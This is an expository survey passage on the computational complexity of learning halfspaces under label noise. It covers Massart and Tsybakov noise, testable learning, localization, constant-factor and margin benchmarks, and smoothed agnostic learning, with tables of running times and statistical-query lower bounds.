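*Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difficulty depends on b, the probability of the target's rarer label. For a fixed η below 1/2, its algorithm takes time N^O(log(1/b)) times a polynomial in 1/ε, and SQ algorithms need N^Ω(log(1/b)). When b is below ε, always predicting the more common label is good enough, so the exponent need not exceed order log(1/ε).

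They also allow flip probabilities of exactly 1/2, so they assume only that the class contains the Bayes classifier. This covers Tsybakov noise for every α. The exponent of N is then of order log(1/ε), and the SQ lower bound shows that this is necessary even for halfspaces through the origin. Earlier algorithms failed here because they tried to recover the target, which is impossible on inputs where the flip probability is 1/2. Predictions on those inputs don't affect the excess error, so a learner can reach opt + ε without matching the target there.

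*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that recovers a target halfspace through the origin when Tsybakov's condition holds with a fixed α. With log-concave inputs, the running time is polynomial in N multiplied by (A/ε)^O(1/α²), where ε is the true error. An exponent that grows like 1/α is unavoidable, because the number of examples any learner needs already has such an exponent.

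The algorithm tests a candidate w by searching for a nonnegative weighting T(x) that makes the average of T(x)·y·(w·x) negative. No such weighting exists for the target halfspace, because at every input its prediction matches the label with probability at least 1/2. For any other halfspace, a weighting confined to the inputs where it and the target disagree makes the average negative. Those inputs are unknown, so the algorithm searches a family of simple weightings concentrated in a narrow band and uses the one it finds to improve w.

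The table compares the running times for Gaussian inputs, with η, α and A fixed.

| Labels | Halfspaces | Known running time | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | All | Polynomial in N and 1/ε | None beyond polynomial |
| Bounded noise | Through the origin | Polynomial in N and 1/ε | None beyond polynomial |
| Bounded noise | All | N^O(log(1/b)) × polynomial in 1/ε | N^Ω(log(1/b)) |
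| Tsybakov noise | Through the origin | Polynomial in N and 1/ε | None beyond polynomial |
| Flip probabilities up to and including 1/2 | All | N^O(log(1/ε)) × a function of ε | N^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| Arbitrary | All | N^O(1/ε²) | N^Ω(1/ε²) |

At ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is about 2.3 and 1/ε² is 100.

### When the assumption about inputs is false

If the inputs are not Gaussian, a learner designed for Gaussian inputs still outputs a hypothesis, but its error guarantee does not apply. Testing that hypothesis on fresh data then cannot show whether another halfspace would do much better.

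Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testable learning, in which the learner may reject the data instead of giving an answer. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- **Soundness:** whatever the distribution, if the learner outputs a hypothesis, its error is at most opt + ε.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs do have the assumed distribution, the learner doesn't reject.

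If a testable learner with ε = 5% accepts the data and outputs a spam filter that is wrong on 30% of messages, the user can conclude that no halfspace is wrong on fewer than 25%.

No finite sample can settle whether the inputs are Gaussian, because a distribution that picks from a huge fixed list of Gaussian points produces the same data until a point repeats. A test does exist for uniformly random bits, but the number of examples it needs grows like 2^(N/2), or about 10¹⁵ for N = 100.

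Rubinfeld and Vasilyan instead test only what regression needs. Their tester estimates the low-degree moments of the inputs, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, and compares them with the Gaussian values. The tester accepts some distributions that are far from Gaussian, but regression still works on them.

To see why moments can be enough, suppose two low-degree polynomials sandwich a halfspace f, so that p₋(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p₊(x) for every x, and their averages under the Gaussian differ by at most ε. The distance between f and p₋ is at most p₊ − p₋, whose average depends only on low-degree moments. That average is therefore at most about ε under any distribution that passes the test, so p₋ still approximates f and the regression proof still holds.

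The original algorithm took time N^O(1/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022) reduced 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε² in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, so learning halfspaces with testing takes little more time than ordinary regression.

For convex sets, testing takes much more time. Regression learns them in time N^O(√N) for a fixed ε, again up to logarithmic factors, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any testable learner needs time 2^Ω(N). The reason is similar to the no-free-lunch proof. Suppose we draw an exponentially long list of Gaussian points and fix each point's label by a coin toss. In high dimensions, almost surely no point lies inside the convex hull of the others, so some convex set contains exactly the positive points, and opt is 0. A learner with a much smaller sample cannot distinguish this list from true Gaussian inputs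 with random labels, which it must accept. It therefore accepts the list too, but cannot predict the labels of points it hasn't seen.

Halfspaces avoid this problem because they cannot fit random labels on so many points. Gollakota and colleagues proved that a class's ability to fit random labels, which Rademacher complexity measures, determines how many examples testable learning needs.

### Testing the noise as well

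Researchers have since applied the idea to other assumptions. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) lists such work on label noise and on differences between training and test data, and extends the idea to algorithms that test properties of functions.

When the assumptions include a noise model, the learner may also reject data whose labels don't fit that model. A polynomial-time testable learner already existed for halfspaces through the origin with bounded noise at a fixed η. In February 2026, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* gave the first testable learner for general halfspaces with this noise and Gaussian inputs. In its running time, the exponent of N is of order 1/(1 − 2η)² times a power of log(1/ε), or of log(1/b) if that is smaller.

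The algorithm gets a candidate halfspace h from an ordinary learner and then checks that no other halfspace is much better. A rival can be better only if the labels mostly contradict h where the two disagree. If the noise is bounded and h is the target, this cannot happen, because the average of h(x)·y is at least 1 − 2η at every input. Checking every possible region of disagreement would take too long, so the algorithm cuts the space into thin stripes parallel to the boundary of h and runs three tests:

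- each stripe contains the share of inputs that a Gaussian would put there
- the low-degree moments within each stripe are close to the Gaussian values
- for every low-degree polynomial q, the average of h(x)·y·q(x)² within the stripe is at least about 1 − 2η times the average of q(x)².

Here q(x)² approximates the region where h and the rival disagree. Within one stripe, h gives every input the same label, so that region is the part of the stripe on one side of the rival's boundary, which makes it easier to approximate.

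The paper also proves that SQ algorithms for the testable problem need time N raised to about 1/(1 − 2η)², even when the boundary is close to the origin. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this exponent is about 1.6 for η = 0.1 and 25 for η = 0.4. An ordinary learner for halfspaces through the origin takes time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), so certifying a good halfspace can be much harder than finding one. As 1 − 2η falls towards ε, the exponent approaches 1/ε², the same as for arbitrary labels.

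## Weaker benchmarks that can be reached faster

Reaching opt + ε for halfspaces with arbitrary labels is slow even when the inputs are Gaussian, and computationally hard when the input distribution is unrestricted. We can still assume nothing about the labels if we compare the learner with a benchmark that is easier to match than opt. Researchers have studied three such benchmarks: a constant multiple of opt, the error of the best halfspace when correctly classified points near the boundary also count as mistakes, and the error of the best halfspace after small random changes to the inputs.

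### A constant multiple of opt

A constant-factor guarantee has the form

err(h) ≤ C·opt + ε

for some fixed C above 1. This relaxation does not help if the inputs are unrestricted, because Daniely ruled out every constant C. With Gaussian inputs, however, it reduces the running time to a polynomial in both N and 1/ε. Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026), in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning*, need only about N/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For N = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000, whereas the polynomial of degree 1/ε² in the previous section had about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients. Their algorithm is also differentially private, meaning that replacing one example barely changes the distribution of its output. Unless the privacy requirement is very strict, this does not raise the order of the sample size.

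The obvious way to seek such a guarantee is to minimise a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes, but this is sensitive to wrong labels far from the boundary. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ), where τ sets the scale, is a common choice. It penalises a wrong label more the farther the input lies from the boundary, so a few distant ones can pull the solution away from the best halfspace. In 2020, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues showed in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that there is a single distribution, with Gaussian inputs and wrong labels far from the origin, on which minimising any convex loss of this kind gives an error of at least order opt·√log(1/opt).

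### Localization

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, avoided this problem by refitting the halfspace on points near its current boundary. Their method works for halfspaces through the origin when the inputs are log-concave, with mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. It starts from a rough weight vector w and repeats three steps:

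1. Keep only the examples in a band around the current boundary, where |w·x| < b.
2. Among the vectors close to w, find one that nearly minimises the hinge loss on those examples, with τ proportional to b.
3. Replace w with this vector, and shrink b and the search radius by a constant factor.

Suppose the current halfspace disagrees with the best one on 8% of inputs. Nearly all these disagreements lie close to the current boundary. If a band around the boundary contains 20% of inputs, and the disagreements outside it make up only 1% of all inputs, then a new halfspace that disagrees with the best one on 15% of the band disagrees with it on 3% + 1% = 4% of all inputs. Halving the disagreement therefore requires only moderate accuracy inside the band, and about log(1/ε) rounds are enough. Minimizing the hinge loss can achieve this accuracy because w·x is usually small in the band for every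 candidate w, which limits the effect of each wrong label.

The factor C arises because the adversary can put all the wrong labels in the band. If opt is 1%, up to 5% of the labels in a band with 20% of the inputs can be wrong. Once the band has shrunk to 2% of the inputs, half of its labels can be wrong, and the learner can make no further progress. The final error is therefore a multiple of opt.

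Diakonikolas and Kontonis's group replaced the rounds with gradient descent on a single loss, the smoothed count of mistakes that also works for bounded noise. The width of the loss's S-shaped curve plays the role of the band. Any sufficiently small width works under bounded noise, but with arbitrary labels the width must be at least a certain multiple of opt, because a very narrow curve would give most of the weight to points near the boundary, which might all be mislabelled. The learner finds a suitable width by binary search and needs about N/ε⁴ examples. For Gaussian inputs, the constants in the proof give a C of about two billion, although a more careful analysis might lower it considerably.

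Until recently, constant-factor learners for halfspaces whose boundary misses the origin, where one label may be very rare, required Gaussian inputs. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, extended the guarantee to all log-concave input distributions with a density in N dimensions. If the best halfspace labels only a fraction p of inputs positive, the algorithm finds a region with a few times p of the inputs in which both labels are common, and learns a halfspace there. The noise rate in this region can be about 1/p times the overall rate, but a disagreement rate there corresponds to only about p times that rate over all inputs, so the two factors cancel.

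### When a constant factor is acceptable

Suppose C = 5. If opt is 1%, the error is at most 5% + ε, so a spam filter might misclassify one message in twenty where the best halfspace misclassifies one in a hundred. Many users could accept that. If opt is 10%, the bound is 50% + ε, which a coin flip satisfies, and if opt is 20%, the bound is 100% + ε, which every hypothesis satisfies.

The relaxation is easiest to defend when the labels came from a halfspace and an adversary then changed a few of them. Even a learner that achieves opt + ε on the changed data can have an error of 2·opt + ε on the original labels. For a learner that achieves C·opt + ε, the bound becomes (C + 1)·opt + ε. At opt = 1% and C = 5, this raises the limit from 2% to 6%, ignoring ε, and both limits go to zero as the fraction of changed labels does.

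A constant-factor guarantee is much harder to defend when opt is high because the class is too limited. In the earlier spam example, the best halfspace over the 100 words has an error of 30%, so a guarantee with C = 5 allows any error up to 150% and excludes nothing. The SQ lower bounds for Gaussian inputs don't rule out constant-factor learners for the same reason, since the hard cases behind those bounds have opt close to 1/2.

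Daniely (2014), in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, brought C arbitrarily close to 1. For inputs uniform on a sphere, the algorithm learns halfspaces through the origin with error (1 + μ)·opt + ε for any μ > 0. It first uses localization to find a halfspace with error of order opt. It keeps that halfspace's predictions outside a strip around the boundary and uses L1 polynomial regression inside the strip. The fraction of inputs in the strip is only a small multiple of opt, so an excess error rate of order μ there adds only about μ·opt to the overall error. The degree of the polynomial therefore depends on μ instead of ε.

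The running time is N raised to about log³(1/μ)/μ², times a polynomial in 1/ε. With μ = 0.1, the error bound (1 + μ)opt + ε is 1.1% + ε when opt is 1% and 22% + ε when opt is 20%. The exponent is then about 1,200, ignoring constants, whereas regression alone would need an exponent of about a million to reduce the excess error to 0.1%. Setting μ to ε/2 restores the opt + ε guarantee, and the running time is then nearly that of ordinary regression.

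Daniely's learner is improper. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gave the first proper version. Both learners are for halfspaces through the origin, and the 2021 paper listed general halfspaces as an open problem even for improper learners.

### Counting near misses as mistakes

The margin benchmark needs no assumption about the inputs except a limit on their length. Suppose that every input has length at most 1, and consider halfspaces through the origin with weight vectors of length at most 1. The margin error of w is

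Pr[y(w·x) ≤ γ].

For a unit vector w, this counts a correct prediction as a mistake if the input lies within γ of the boundary. Let opt_γ be the smallest margin error of any halfspace, which is never below opt. The learner must achieve

err(h) ≤ C·opt_γ + ε,

where err(h) is the ordinary observed error, so the learner's own near misses don't count against it. About 1/(γ²ε²) examples are enough, however many coordinates there are. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, that is a million, ignoring constants.

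In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) worked out how the running time depends on C. The table combines their algorithms with earlier ones. It leaves out a factor polynomial in N and 1/ε, and ignores constants and logarithms in the exponents.

| Coefficient C | Output | Remaining factor in the time | γ = 0.1, ε = 1% |
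|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halfspace | (1/ε)^(1/γ²) | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 1 | Any rule | 2^(1/γ) | 1,000 |
| 1 + δ, for δ up to 1 | Halfspace | 2^(1/(δγ²)) | 10³⁰ for C = 2 |
| Larger constants | Halfspace | (1/ε)^(1/(Cγ)²) | 10⁸ for C = 5 |
| 1/γ | Halfspace | None | 1 for C = 10 |

The Perceptron achieves the guarantee in the last row, but with C = 10 a coin flip satisfies it once opt_γ reaches 5%. The improper learner in the second row is much faster than the proper one with the same C, but its sample size is also exponential in 1/γ.

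The algorithm for C = 1 + δ keeps a current vector w and searches for the difference between w and the best vector w*. Suppose w misclassifies, or classifies with a margin below γ/2, more than a (1 + δ)·opt_γ fraction of the inputs. Then w* classifies at least a δ/2 fraction of those failures correctly with a margin of γ. On each of these, w*·x and w·x differ by at least γ/2, so ((w* − w)·x)² averages at least δγ²/8 over all the failures.

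Because inputs have length at most 1, the averages of (v·x)² over the inputs x, summed over any set of perpendicular unit vectors v, total at most 1. Only a few directions can therefore have large averages, and the learner can compute those directions from the sample. A substantial part of w* − w must lie in the space they span. For each point of a fine grid in that space, the learner adds the point to w and repeats the process from the new vector. It guesses at most about 8/(δγ²) coordinates in total, or 800 for γ = 0.1 and δ = 1, even if the inputs have millions of coordinates. Finally, it outputs the candidate with the fewest margin errors on the sample.

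A much faster proper algorithm is unlikely. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi proved that for any constant C, a proper learner's running time must include a factor of nearly 2^(1/γ²), assuming that 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. Achieving C = 1 is even harder. If a proper learner achieved it in time with a fixed polynomial dependence on N and 1/ε for every γ, it could be used to find k mutually connected points in a network faster than most researchers believe possible.

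### What a margin leaves out

The margin benchmark makes sense if inputs contain small measurement errors, because a prediction very close to the boundary might change if someone measured the input again. With slightly different constants, the algorithm's output halfspace also satisfies the same bound on its margin error at a margin of 0.99γ, so most of its predictions also stay the same under small changes to the input.

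However, opt_γ can be close to useless even when a perfect halfspace exists. Suppose the first coordinate of each input is 0.99 or −0.99 at random, independently of the label. The second coordinate is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and its sign is the label. The halfspace x₂ ≥ 0 makes no mistakes, so opt = 0. But with γ = 0.1, every input lies within γ of its boundary, so opt_γ counts all its predictions as errors. A vector that gives weight to the first coordinate can get a large margin, but only on the half of the inputs where the weighted coordinate has the same sign as the label. So opt_γ is 50%, and random guessing satisfies the guarantee.

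In this case, opt_γ falls to about 14% if the designer multiplies the second coordinate by ten and then shrinks all inputs to fit the length limit. An invertible linear change of units never affects opt, because it only changes the weights of the best halfspace. A margin guarantee therefore depends on how the designer scales the inputs, and with a poor choice of scale it can be weak even when an excellent halfspace exists.

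### Perturbing the inputs

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed a more gradual way to discount near misses. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate before the concept labels the input, and let

opt_σ = the smallest value, over f in C, of Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y],

where C is again the concept class and z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. A smoothed agnostic learner must achieve err(h) ≤ opt_σ + ε. It trains on the original inputs, and its hypothesis is also judged on them. Only the benchmark includes the perturbation.

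If σ = 0, this is ordinary agnostic learning. As σ grows, the perturbed input tells us less about the label, and all concepts perform about equally badly. In between, a perturbation is less likely to change a halfspace's prediction the farther the input is from the boundary. The probability is 50% at the boundary, 16% at distance σ and 2% at distance 2σ. With σ = 0.043, a correct prediction with a margin of 0.1 stays correct 99% of the time, so opt_σ is at most opt_γ + 1%. An error guarantee of opt_σ + ε therefore implies one of opt_γ + 1% + ε.

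The algorithm is L1 polynomial regression again. No low-degree polynomial can follow the jump of a halfspace on every distribution of inputs, but the proof now needs only an approximation of

g(x) = the average of f(x + σz) over z,

which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 over a distance of a few σ. Since g(x) lies between −1 and 1, |g(x) − y| equals 1 − y·g(x), and for the best f this averages exactly 2·opt_σ. The rest of the regression proof goes through with opt_σ in place of opt.

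This works whenever extreme inputs are rare enough. The standard condition is sub-Gaussian tails, meaning the chance of a large value of w·x falls at least as fast as it would for a Gaussian. The inputs can otherwise be discrete or irregular, and the condition covers some of the distributions used in hardness proofs. Chandrasekaran's group explain that those proofs rely on an exact fit between the inputs and the best concept, and that the perturbation breaks this fit.

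In the original analysis, the exponent of N was a polynomial in 1/σ and 1/ε. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, reduced the running time for halfspaces to

N^O(log(1/ε)/σ²),

up to logarithmic factors in 1/σ in the exponent. They also handled inputs with heavier, exponential tails, at a much higher cost. For bits, Gaussian noise makes little sense, so Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, instead flip each bit of the input with probability σ. Their exponent is a polynomial in 1/σ and 1/ε.

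In February 2026, Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, showed that regression is close to the best possible SQ algorithm for this task. Even with Gaussian inputs, SQ algorithms need time

N^Ω(1/(σ + ε)² + log(1/ε)).

The proof uses the same duality argument as the lower bound for opt + ε, with g in place of the halfspace. For σ = 0.3 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in 1/σ, the exponent is about 51 in the upper bound and 15 in the lower bound. Reaching opt + ε with Gaussian inputs would take an exponent of 10,000. An exponent of 51 is much smaller, but N⁵¹ is still far too large for any computer to handle.

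### When a perturbed benchmark is fair

If the inputs are spread out, few of them lie near any boundary, and opt_σ can't be much larger than opt. When the inputs are standard Gaussian and the best halfspace passes through the origin, a perturbation changes the halfspace's prediction with probability arctan(σ)/π, which is 9.3% for σ = 0.3. So opt_σ is at most 10.3% when opt is 1%, and at most 29.3% when opt is 20%. A guarantee of 5·opt is better in the first case, where it equals 5%, but worthless in the second, where it equals 100%. A smaller σ reduces the 9.3%, but with σ of order ε the exponent of N is again of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

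The benchmark is much weaker when the labels depend on differences smaller than σ. In the example with two coordinates, the perturbation is much larger than the second coordinate, so opt_σ is about 43% for σ = 0.3 even though opt is zero. A user may not want to depend on that coordinate if it is an unreliable measurement, but if it is an exact record, such as a small price difference, a learner can meet the benchmark while ignoring useful information.

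Combining the relaxations might reduce the running time further. Diakonikolas and Kane leave open whether a learner can reach an error of a constant multiple of opt_σ, plus ε, in time polynomial in N, 1/σ and 1/ε.
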